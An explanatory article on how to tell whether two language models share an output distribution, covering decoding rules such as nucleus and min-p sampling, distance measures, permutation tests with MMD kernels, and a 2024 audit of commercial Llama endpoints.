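# Comparing language models by sampling their outputs under a fixed decoding rule

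## What is compared when two language models are compared by their outputs?

Comparing two language models by their outputs means giving them the same prompts and judging from their responses whether they behave differently. A company that rents access to a model may want to know whether the provider has swapped it for a cheaper version. A provider that has made its software faster may want to know whether the answers have changed. In either case, a single pair of answers provides little evidence, because most models give different answers when given the same prompt twice. The comparison therefore has to cover all the texts each model can produce and the probability of each.

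### From next-token probabilities to whole responses

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, such as a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into next-token probabilities that sum to 1. A separate procedure then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. The decoding rule is this procedure together with all its settings.

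Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, so it should return the same text each time. Ancestral sampling draws each token at random from the model's unaltered next-token distribution. Temperature (T) reshapes the distribution before the draw. Softmax gives a token with score s a probability proportional to exp(s), and temperature changes this to exp(s/T). If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. Microsoft's reference for OpenAI models on its cloud lists a temperature range of 0 to 2 and a default of 1. Other rules exclude the less likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p.

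Multiply the next-token probabilities along a response, each taken after the decoding rule has altered it, and the product is the probability of the whole response:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Let x be a prompt and y a response of n tokens. The probabilities of all possible responses to x make up the output distribution. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that this distribution depends on the decoding rule as well as the model. Changing the temperature, for example, changes the output distribution even though the model's weights stay the same. So let P and Q be the output distributions of two models, A and B, under the same decoding rule.

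Greedy decoding is a poor choice for that shared rule because it can hide differences between models. Suppose A gives three tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and B gives the same tokens 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Greedy decoding returns the first token from both. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, object for this reason to using greedy decoding to audit commercial services. They argue that such audits check only the most probable token in each next-token distribution, while users of the services often sample.

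A and B also have to include the software that serves the models, because it can change the distribution of outputs. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, ran a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with identical weights on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Both runs used temperature 1 and sampled from the 20 most likely tokens. For 500-token responses to one prompt, the distance between the two output distributions was 0.586, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no output in common). The distance grew with response length. Small numerical differences in how the two programs compute the scores were enough to produce this difference in outputs.

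Comparing two models requires many prompts, and the prompt distribution is the rule for choosing them. Gao and colleagues write it as π, a distribution over m prompts. They count two models, P and Q, as equal on a task if π(x)P(y|x) = π(x)Q(y|x) for every prompt x and response y, so the models must match on every prompt that π can supply. Models that are equal under π may still differ on other prompts. If two models agree on arithmetic but differ on poetry, a set of sums won't show the difference. The size of a difference also depends on the prompt. Price and colleagues repeated their measurement on six prompts, including a story, a coding task and an explanation in Chinese, and the distance varied by about as much as its own magnitude.

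### Why the comparison runs on samples

In principle, one could compare models A and B by listing every possible response with its probability under each model, but there are too many responses to list. Gao and colleagues report that Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. That allows 128,256²⁵⁰ different responses of 250 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. A modest number of samples can be informative only because nearly all of these responses are gibberish with almost no probability.

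Even without the list, access to token probabilities would make the distance between P and Q much easier to estimate, because the product above gives the probability of any particular response. Price and colleagues describe a simple method that draws many responses y from P, computes 1 − Q(y|x)/P(y|x) for each, replaces negative values with 0, and averages the results. By their bound, about 740 responses are enough for the estimate to be within 0.05 of the true distance with 95% confidence, however long the responses are.

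Few services now return token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the main commercial models return. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them for up to 20 tokens per step, but Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also returned up to 20, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, only in some configurations. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) also did not return them.

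Even when a service reports probabilities, they may not be the ones that produced the text. Price and colleagues used SGLang to score responses it had just generated, and its scoring interface gave 37% of them a probability of zero. If a model reasons before answering and the service hides the reasoning, the probability of the visible answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. Nobody can compute that sum, but samples of the answer are still easy to collect.

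Users also can't fully control the decoding rule. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k, and Microsoft has listed temperature and top-p as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. The provider chooses the rule for such models, so a user comparing models from two companies has to assume that both companies use the same one. Where users can change a setting, doing so may also affect something else. For example, Anthropic puts a statistical watermark in the text of some models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 may produce text without it when a request uses a non-default temperature.

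### Average scores and whole distributions

Most published comparisons of language models reduce each model to an average score, such as the share of questions answered correctly. An invented example shows how much such a score can leave out. Two models each respond to the same factual question many times, and every response falls into one of three classes.

| Response | Model A (P) | Model B (Q) | Absolute difference |
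|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Models A and B are both right 70% of the time, so a benchmark that counts right answers gives them the same score. But B gives misleading answers three times as often as A, which makes it much worse for someone who acts on the answers.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a difference in how consistently two models answer. Suppose A is always right on 70 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 30, while B is right 70% of the time on every question. The pooled counts of right and wrong answers agree, even though asking again helps with B and is useless with A. The difference shows only if each response is kept with its prompt, as in Gao and colleagues' definition of equality.

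### Two measures of distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The total variation distance in the table is ½ × (0.00 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. This means that 20 percentage points is the largest difference between the two models in how often their outputs have any yes-or-no property. The distance also limits the difference between their average scores on any scale from 0 to 1, so a small distance guarantees similar benchmark results. Two models can also have similar benchmark results without a small distance, as the table shows.

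TV can also be understood in terms of guessing. Suppose someone sees one response, from A or B with equal chance, and has to name the source. The best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% here. This guesser says A for "I don't know", says B for a wrong answer, and tosses a coin otherwise. If the two models' responses were coupled samples, drawn with shared randomness, they could be made to match up to 80% of the time.

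KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

The KL divergence depends on the order in which the models are compared. KL(Q‖P), averaged over B's outputs, is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.33. KL(P‖Q), averaged over A's outputs, is infinite because A sometimes outputs "I don't know" and B never does, so the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. If B output "I don't know" in place of a wrong answer once in a hundred responses, KL(P‖Q) would drop from infinity to 0.49, while the total variation distance would fall only from 0.20 to 0.19.

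This sensitivity matters a great deal when the decoding rule cuts tokens off, since two models will seldom cut exactly the same ones. In the experiment with the two serving programs, about half of the measured distance (0.29 of 0.586) came from responses containing at least one token that one of the programs had excluded, and a single such response makes an estimate of the KL divergence infinite. Price and colleagues argue for total variation distance for this reason. KL divergence, however, is easy to compute from token probabilities, because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. It also has no upper limit, whereas total variation distance stops at 1 and so cannot distinguish a large difference from an enormous one.

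### What a statistical test decides

When only samples are available, P and Q are unknown, and two finite sets of responses will differ somewhat even if they come from the same distribution. A hypothesis test is a way to check whether the sets differ by more than chance would explain. It starts from the null hypothesis that P and Q are equal on the chosen prompts.

Suppose each model in the table gives 20 responses, and four of the 40 read "I don't know", all from A. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which model a response came from, so the four were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40. The chance that all four come from the same model is then 0.106. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is commonly rejected when the p-value is 0.05 or lower, so it is not rejected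 here. That threshold limits the false-positive rate, the share of comparisons between identical distributions in which the test reports a difference, to at most 5%.

Yet P and Q differ by construction. The test had low power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. With 20 responses per model, reaching the threshold requires at least five "I don't know" responses from A and none from B, and A produces that many only 37% of the time. With 40 responses per model, the power rises to 84%. A test that finds no difference therefore doesn't show that two models are the same, because it may have used too few responses.

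Whether P and Q differ, by how much, and in what respect are three separate questions. A p-value helps answer the first but gives little information about the second. If each model gives 40 responses instead of 20, and eight of A's and none of B's read "I don't know", the p-value falls from 0.106 to 0.005, although the observed rates are the same. With enough samples, a difference too small for any user to notice will produce a tiny p-value. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore reports an effect size, an estimate of how far the responses have shifted, next to every p-value.

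The differences a comparison can detect depend on what it measures. The test above counted one kind of response, so it would have missed a difference in tone or length. Gao and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from the average similarity of samples within and across the two sets. They note that if similarity depends only on correctness, the distance can be zero for models whose outputs differ. A comparison of exact strings errs in the opposite direction, by treating answers with the same meaning as different. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two medical answers that recommend the same treatment, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". If A always gave one and B always gave the other, the total variation distance between them would be 1, the largest possible.

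## What does nucleus sampling do to a model's output distribution?

P and Q depend on the decoding rule as well as on the models, so a comparison of A and B also reflects what the rule does to each of them. Chat products often use nucleus sampling, or top-p. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the default in conversational systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and as having largely replaced top-k sampling. At every step, nucleus sampling removes the least likely tokens and makes the others more likely. The change at one step is usually small, but the changes multiply over a response, so the resulting distribution can be very different from that of ancestral sampling.

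### The procedure at a single step

The rule has one setting, a threshold p, which usually lies between 0.9 and 1. To pick each token, the decoding software does the following:

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most likely token to the least likely.
2. Add up the probabilities from the top until the total reaches p.
3. Cut off all the tokens further down the list.
4. Divide each remaining probability by the total of those that remain, so that they sum to 1 again.
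5. Draw the next token from these rescaled probabilities.

With a vocabulary of five tokens whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.04, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 keeps the first three, because the running total is 0.50, then 0.80, then 0.91. These three tokens are the nucleus, and their total of 0.91 is the retained mass. It is slightly above p because the nucleus includes the token that crosses the threshold. Dividing the three probabilities by 0.91 gives 0.549, 0.330 and 0.121, and the other two tokens can no longer appear.

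Dividing by the total leaves the ratios between the surviving tokens' probabilities unchanged. It also keeps the new distribution as close as possible to the old one, as measured by KL divergence. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) derives top-k sampling by minimising this divergence plus a fixed penalty for every token kept. For any given set of kept tokens, dividing by their total probability gives the minimum. In the example, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.91), or 0.094, and the total variation distance is 0.09, the total probability of the tokens that the rule cut off.

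The size of the nucleus depends on how concentrated the model's distribution is. If one token has a probability of 0.95, the nucleus at p = 0.9 is that token alone, and the step is the same as greedy decoding. If 1,000 tokens have a probability of 0.001 each, the nucleus holds 900 of them. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the rule because top-k sampling can't adjust the number of tokens it keeps. With k = 40, top-k discards 960 of the 1,000 equally likely tokens and makes the remaining 40 25 times as likely as before. When one token has a probability of 0.95, top-k still keeps 39 others and raises their probabilities a little. Nucleus sampling always retains at least p of the probability mass, so it can't raise any token's probability by a factor of more than 1/p, which is 1.11 at p = 0.9.

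### Temperature and the order of operations

Decoding software usually applies the temperature before finding the nucleus, so the temperature affects which tokens are kept. At a temperature of 0.5, the five probabilities become 0.702, 0.253, 0.034, 0.007 and 0.004, and two tokens are enough to reach 0.9. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.352, 0.272, 0.165, 0.111 and 0.099, and it takes four tokens. The effect can be much larger with a real vocabulary, which has a tail of many thousands of tokens. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) warns that high temperatures let large numbers of low-quality tokens through the top-p cutoff.

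Some software truncates before it applies the temperature. La Rosa (2026) points out in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, does this. In the example, the nucleus would then contain three tokens at every temperature. The order doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because temperature doesn't change their ranking. La Rosa found that swapping the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Still, two services that both report "temperature 1.3, top-p 0.9" may use different decoding rules, so anyone who wants to hold the rule fixed has to check the order too.

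### From tokens to whole responses

Let M(y|x) be the probability of a response under ancestral sampling, or under temperature alone if the temperature comes first. It is a product of next-token probabilities. Nucleus sampling replaces each factor by zero if the token is outside the nucleus, and otherwise divides it by the retained mass at that step, Zₜ. A response that contains even one excluded token therefore has probability zero. Any other response has the probability

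P(y|x) = M(y|x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Each Z lies between p and 1. For a response of 200 tokens and p = 0.95, dividing by Z at every token can raise the response's probability by a factor of up to 28,500. The factor is usually smaller, because Z is close to 1 wherever the model is nearly certain. If Z were 0.98 at every token, the factor would be 57, and only one ancestral sample in 57 would consist entirely of tokens from the nucleus.

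The total variation distance between the output distributions under ancestral and nucleus sampling equals the chance that an ancestral sample contains at least one excluded token. This is because responses with an excluded token lose all their probability, and no other response becomes less likely. If the retained mass is 0.98 at every step, the distance is 0.98 after 200 tokens. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves a more general version for any two rules that cut the same sorted list, provided one of them never keeps more tokens than the other.

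Nucleus sampling can remove a model's most likely response, because it drops unlikely tokens at each step rather than unlikely whole responses. Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 8% of the time and stops there. Otherwise it says "Yes" and adds one of 100 equally likely explanations, each a single token long. "No" is the most likely response, since each "Yes" with its explanation has a probability of 0.92%. At p = 0.9, the first nucleus contains only "Yes", whose probability of 0.92 already exceeds the threshold, so no number of samples would show that the model ever answers "No". The second nucleus contains 90 of the explanations, and each of these responses ends up with a probability of 0.0092/(0.92 × 0.90), or 1.1%. Dropping the least likely whole responses while keeping at least 90% of the probability would instead remove ten explanations and keep "No", raising its probability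 to 8.8%.

Nucleus sampling doesn't raise the probabilities of all the remaining responses by the same factor. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, show that step-by-step rescaling can make the less likely of two responses the more likely one. They compare it with a "global" version, which excludes the same responses but multiplies the probabilities of all the others by one common factor. By their bound, the KL divergence between the two versions is at most ln(1/p) per token for nucleus sampling, or 0.05 at p = 0.95. The corresponding bound for top-k, with k = 50 and their models' vocabulary of 50,432 tokens, is 6.9, which allows far more distortion. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, study the step-by-step rescaling factor, 1/(Z₁ × … × Zₙ). Khanbayov and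 Kurban report that Kempton and Burrell found the factor's variation between responses to matter more than its average, as one would expect, since a factor shared by every response would cancel out.

This distortion seems to improve the text. Nobody can compute the global version exactly, so Gareev and colleagues approximated it by drawing 500 ordinary samples in turn and accepting or rejecting each one. They did this 200 times per setting, with four Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most settings the global texts scored lower on MAUVE, which measured their closeness to human web text, and the ordinary ones tended to be longer and less repetitive. A likely explanation, given the formula, is that a longer response is multiplied by more factors of 1/Z, while a repetitive one gains little because one token has nearly all the probability at each step. But the models were small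 and generated text without a prompt, so the result may not carry over to a modern chat model.

### Why cut the tail off?

Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling because models of the time got stuck in loops under greedy decoding and produced nonsense under ancestral sampling. They blamed the nonsense on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens whose probabilities are individually low but add up to too much. If senseless tokens make up only 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model conditions everything after it on that mistake. In one of their examples, ancestral sampling produced a news story about whales that mentioned a "umidauda migration".

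To compare decoding rules, Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model from OpenAI. Each passage continued the opening of a web document for up to 200 tokens. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A value of 12 is equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step. The aim was to match the perplexity of human text rather than minimize it. The repetition column gives the share of passages that ended in a loop. HUSE combines human judgements with the model's probabilities, and a higher score means the text is harder to tell from human writing.

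| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetition (%) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 | – |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling came closest to human perplexity and had the highest HUSE score. Its lead over top-k with k = 640 was small, and that setting matched the human repetition rate exactly. Its lead was large over top-k with k = 40, a value much closer to what people used in practice.

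The HUSE score of 0.97 is for a mixture of nucleus sampling and the full distribution, not for nucleus sampling alone. For each rule, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages seemed, and a classifier then tried to separate human from machine text using the ratings and the model's probabilities. At first both truncation rules scored nearly 0. People liked their text, but the classifier could easily detect it because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed the truncated distribution with the full one, giving the full one a weight of 0.1.

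### A proof that truncation can work

Holtzman and colleagues had evidence that truncation helps, but no proof. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) provided one for rules that discard every token below some probability. Suppose a model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability. The true probabilities of the tokens that can occur in real text sum to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least 0.95 in total. That leaves at most 0.05 for any token that could never occur, so a rule that keeps only tokens above 0.05 will never produce one. In general, if the model underestimates no log-probability by more than δ, a threshold of 1 − exp(−δ) removes every impossible token.

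The threshold that provides this guarantee also removes every genuine token with a probability below 0.05. If 1,000 continuations were equally likely, it would remove them all. Nucleus sampling avoids this by keeping less likely tokens when the distribution is flat, but at those steps its effective threshold may be too low for the proof to apply. Finlayson and colleagues regard such changing thresholds as guesses about where the model's errors are small. They also acknowledge that the "true" distribution of a language is unclear, and they use the distribution of internet text instead.

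They trace some of the errors to the softmax bottleneck. A model computes its scores for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every possible pattern of probabilities. Their alternative rule uses the structure of these errors to decide which tokens to keep, and can reject a token while keeping a less likely one. In a toy case with probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, it rejects the middle token but keeps the least likely one, which no probability threshold could do. In tests on GPT-2, however, the gains were modest and mostly confined to settings close to greedy decoding. In one such setting, human raters preferred the new rule's text 48% to 47%.

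Nucleus sampling can also remove too many tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) found that this happens when the model is fairly certain, as it was with "No" in the example above. The paper also says that it is very difficult to work out which kinds of whole texts any truncation rule forbids.

### Newer truncation rules

Of the twelve truncation rules that Khanbayov and Kurban list, ten keep the most likely tokens and differ only in how many they keep. Locally typical sampling, one of the exceptions, keeps tokens whose surprisal (negative log probability) is close to the average for the model's distribution. It can therefore exclude the most likely token, and at one setting it did so at 8.8% of steps.

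Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* proposed in 2024, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Top-nσ works on the scores before softmax and keeps those within n standard deviations of the highest. Applied to the five-token example, with temperature first, the rules keep these numbers of tokens:

| Rule | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
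| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Researchers dispute whether the newer rules produce better text. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) reported that min-p consistently beat existing methods in both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that the paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling without truncation. They ran 12 tests of whether min-p scored higher than another rule, and only one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also used about 6,000 GPU-hours to compare the rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found min-p largely indistinguishable from the others when they tried the same number of settings for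 each rule. Min-p's developers then ran a new human study, which changed several things, including the order of temperature and truncation. In Schaeffer and colleagues' interpretation, min-p led in that study only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

La Rosa offers a way to reconcile the claims. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Six of them scored 17 to 38 points lower on the multiple-choice questions at 1.3 than at 0.7, mostly because they rambled until they hit the length limit or never gave an answer. La Rosa compared truncation rules on four fragile models, and every rule improved their accuracy at 1.3. Six models that kept their accuracy showed no clear benefit from any rule at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest measured gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per task, the true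 gain could be as large as 9.

Other researchers also found that top-p performs poorly at high temperatures. In *Beyond Truncation*, Xue, Du and colleagues (2026) found that one model's GSM8K accuracy under top-p fell from 80% at temperature 1 to 0.3% at temperature 2. With p-less, a newer rule that has no setting to tune, it fell only from 84% to 70%. In *Top-H Decoding*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025) tested open-ended writing, which La Rosa did not. Their rule limits the entropy, or uncertainty, of the kept tokens to a fraction of the original distribution's entropy. As the temperature rose, quality fell much less with this rule than with top-p.

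The evidence at ordinary temperatures is less consistent. At temperature 1, Xue and colleagues found that top-p and min-p scored within 3 points of each other on mathematics, but top-p scored 4 to 13 points below their new rule. Their comparison starts at temperature 1, so it doesn't show whether the models were already less accurate there than at lower temperatures, as one of La Rosa's was. On current evidence, top-p is a poor choice at high temperatures, but the case for replacing it at ordinary ones is weak.

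Two decoding rules can have similar accuracy but different output distributions. Khanbayov and Kurban ran min-p and top-p on the same small model, at temperature 1 and with common settings, using the same random draws for both as far as possible. Within 1,024 tokens, 94% of the pairs of texts had diverged. In a separate check of eight pairs of rules, with texts of 256 tokens, accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points within each pair.

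## How can a test tell whether two sets of outputs share one distribution?

The earlier test on "I don't know" answers required choosing first which answers to count, but an auditor seldom knows in advance how two models will differ. Counting identical texts doesn't help much either, because long responses almost never repeat word for word, even when they come from the same model. The test that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024 instead compares how similar the responses are. If A and B have the same output distribution, a response from A should resemble B's responses as much as it resembles A's other responses.

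The auditor sends the same prompts to models A and B with the same decoding settings and collects N responses from each. Usually A is a trusted reference, such as published weights run on the auditor's own computer, and B is a commercial service that claims to run those weights. A can also be the same service at an earlier date, if the auditor wants to test for changes over time.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

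The test needs a kernel, a function k that takes two responses and returns a number for how similar they are. For one prompt, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two output distributions is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here E stands for an average over random draws, y and y′ are independent responses from A, and z and z′ are independent responses from B. The first two terms are the average similarity within each model, and the last is twice the average similarity across them. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are the same and the MMD is zero. (Many statisticians call this quantity the squared MMD.)

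To estimate the MMD, the auditor averages the similarity over pairs of responses, leaving out pairs of a response with itself. When there are several prompts, Gao and colleagues set the kernel to zero for responses to different prompts, so only pairs of responses to the same prompt affect the result.

Suppose there is one prompt and every response has three tokens. A returns "a b c" and "a b d", and B returns "a e c" and "a e d". Let the kernel count the positions at which two responses have the same token. A's responses match each other at two positions, and so do B's. The four pairs across the models match at 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

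### From a distance to a p-value

An estimate of 1 means little without knowing how large an estimate chance alone would produce. The permutation procedure finds this out from the responses already collected:

1. Compute the MMD estimate for the real sets of responses.
2. Pool all the responses and ignore which model each came from.
3. Divide the pool at random into two groups of N and compute the estimate again.
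4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of these random divisions with an estimate at least as large as the real one.

If P and Q are equal and the draws are independent, every division of the pool is equally likely to be the real one. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. It fails if, for example, a service returns stored copies of earlier answers.

In the toy case, there are only three ways to divide four responses into two pairs. The real division gives 1, and so does grouping the responses by whether they end in "c" or "d". Pairing "a b c" with "a e d" gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 2 = −2. Two of the three divisions, including the real one, give at least 1, so the p-value is 2/3. A's second token was always "b" and B's was always "e", but two responses from each model are too few to establish the difference, because even the best possible result would have a p-value of 1/3.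 With a single prompt, three responses per model allow ten divisions and four allow 35, so a test of this kind needs at least four responses per model to reach the 0.05 threshold.

Realistic samples can be divided in too many ways to list, so software draws some divisions at random. Rauba and colleagues add one to both the number of extreme divisions and the total, so the p-value is never zero. They also warn against shuffling the similarity scores instead of the responses, because each response contributes to many scores and the scores are therefore not independent.

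An auditor who can sample the reference model cheaply can instead draw both sets from P repeatedly and record how large the estimates get. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times per setting for their main results. They found similar power when they repeated some of the experiments with the permutation procedure. The permutation procedure is more practical when every response costs money, because it needs no further samples.

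### Three kernels

The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gao and colleagues compared three:

- The exact-match kernel is 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The all-substrings kernel counts the runs of tokens that two responses share, of every length and wherever they occur.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, as in the toy case. Its name comes from the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ.

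They give different estimates for the toy case:

| Division of the four responses | Exact match | All substrings | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a b c", "a b d" and "a e c", "a e d" (real) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| "a b c", "a e c" and "a b d", "a e d" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "a b c", "a e d" and "a b d", "a e c" | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| p-value | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The test detects no difference between A and B with the exact-match kernel because no response occurs twice. With the all-substrings kernel, it identifies the real division because A's responses share the substring "a b" and B's share "a e".

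With either of these two kernels, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are equal, so enough samples will reveal any difference. The Hamming kernel lacks this guarantee. For one prompt, its MMD works out as

MMD(P, Q) = Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²

where Pᵢ(v) is the probability that A's response has token v at position i, and Qᵢ(v) is the same for B. The formula compares the positions one at a time and ignores how they go together. If A returns "a c" or "b d" with equal chance, and B returns "a d" or "b c", the Hamming MMD is zero although the models have no output in common.

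In practice, the guarantee mattered less than sensitivity in small samples. The Hamming kernel was the most powerful of the three kernels in nearly all of Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### How much the test can detect

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power by altering models in known ways and counting how often the test rejected the null hypothesis. Each set of 25 prompts asked for continuations of 100-character snippets from Wikipedia in five languages. The models generated responses of at most 50 tokens at temperature 1 with no truncation. Each altered version was compared with the full-precision model, which stores every weight in 32 bits. The altered versions either had a statistical watermark or were quantized, which means they stored their weights in fewer bits (16, 8 or 4) to make the model cheaper to run.

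With an average of 10 responses per prompt, or 250 from each model, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. On Wikipedia prompts in all five languages, the exact-match test detected the watermark and the 8-bit and 4-bit versions only 4% to 5% of the time. On coding problems, it detected the 4-bit version 77% of the time, presumably because short pieces of code repeat more often than prose. The Hamming test detected the 4-bit version every time on coding problems.

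The median hides large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the Hamming test rejected the null hypothesis, with 10 responses per prompt. The last column compares the reference with itself, so it shows the false-positive rate.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 | 5 |
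| Llama-3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 | 4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The test was much weaker against 16-bit versions. As Gao and colleagues added responses, its power rose slowly while other tests reached 100%, so the Hamming kernel is probably insensitive to whatever changes at 16 bits. The change may still matter to users, since Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of a set of coding problems at 32 bits but only 39% at 16 bits in the same study.

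These results come from comparing responses token by token. Commercial services often return plain text, and different models split text into tokens differently, so an audit usually has to compare characters. Comparing characters raises the number of positions from 50 to as many as about 1,000 and lowers the test's power. For Llama-3 8B, power fell from 93% to 38% against the 4-bit version and from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit version. Collecting 50 responses per prompt raised power to 100% and 96%, respectively.

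Larger changes were easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B (trained it further) on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code. The test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the examples. It could detect training on code even from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. The test also compared 13 models by the characters in their outputs and told every pair apart in every trial, except for pairs within the Llama family, where power ranged from 53% to 100%.

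Because the MMD is a distance, its estimates can also rank models by how much they differ. Gao and colleagues estimated it for all pairs of the 13 models, with 100 responses per prompt. Models from the same family were usually closer to each other than models of the same size, which suggests that training data affects outputs more than scale does. But some models from the same family were not close, such as a preview version of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

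### The 2024 audit of Llama services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the Hamming test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models published by Meta. Because companies commonly served models at 16 bits, the test rejected the null hypothesis only if an endpoint's responses differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. The significance threshold was 0.01, or lower for models tested on several tasks. An endpoint failed if at least five of ten repeated tests rejected the null hypothesis.

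Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. All the Together endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. Auditing the most expensive endpoint cost less than $1 per task. The results describe the services as they were in 2024, and they may have changed since.

Some of the deviations were large. For Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the published weights, on a scale where a response's similarity to itself is 1. That is the same as the distance between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. In the sample responses that Gao and colleagues print, all three of Perplexity's continuations of one prompt give the same publisher and year for a book, whereas the reference's continuations vary.

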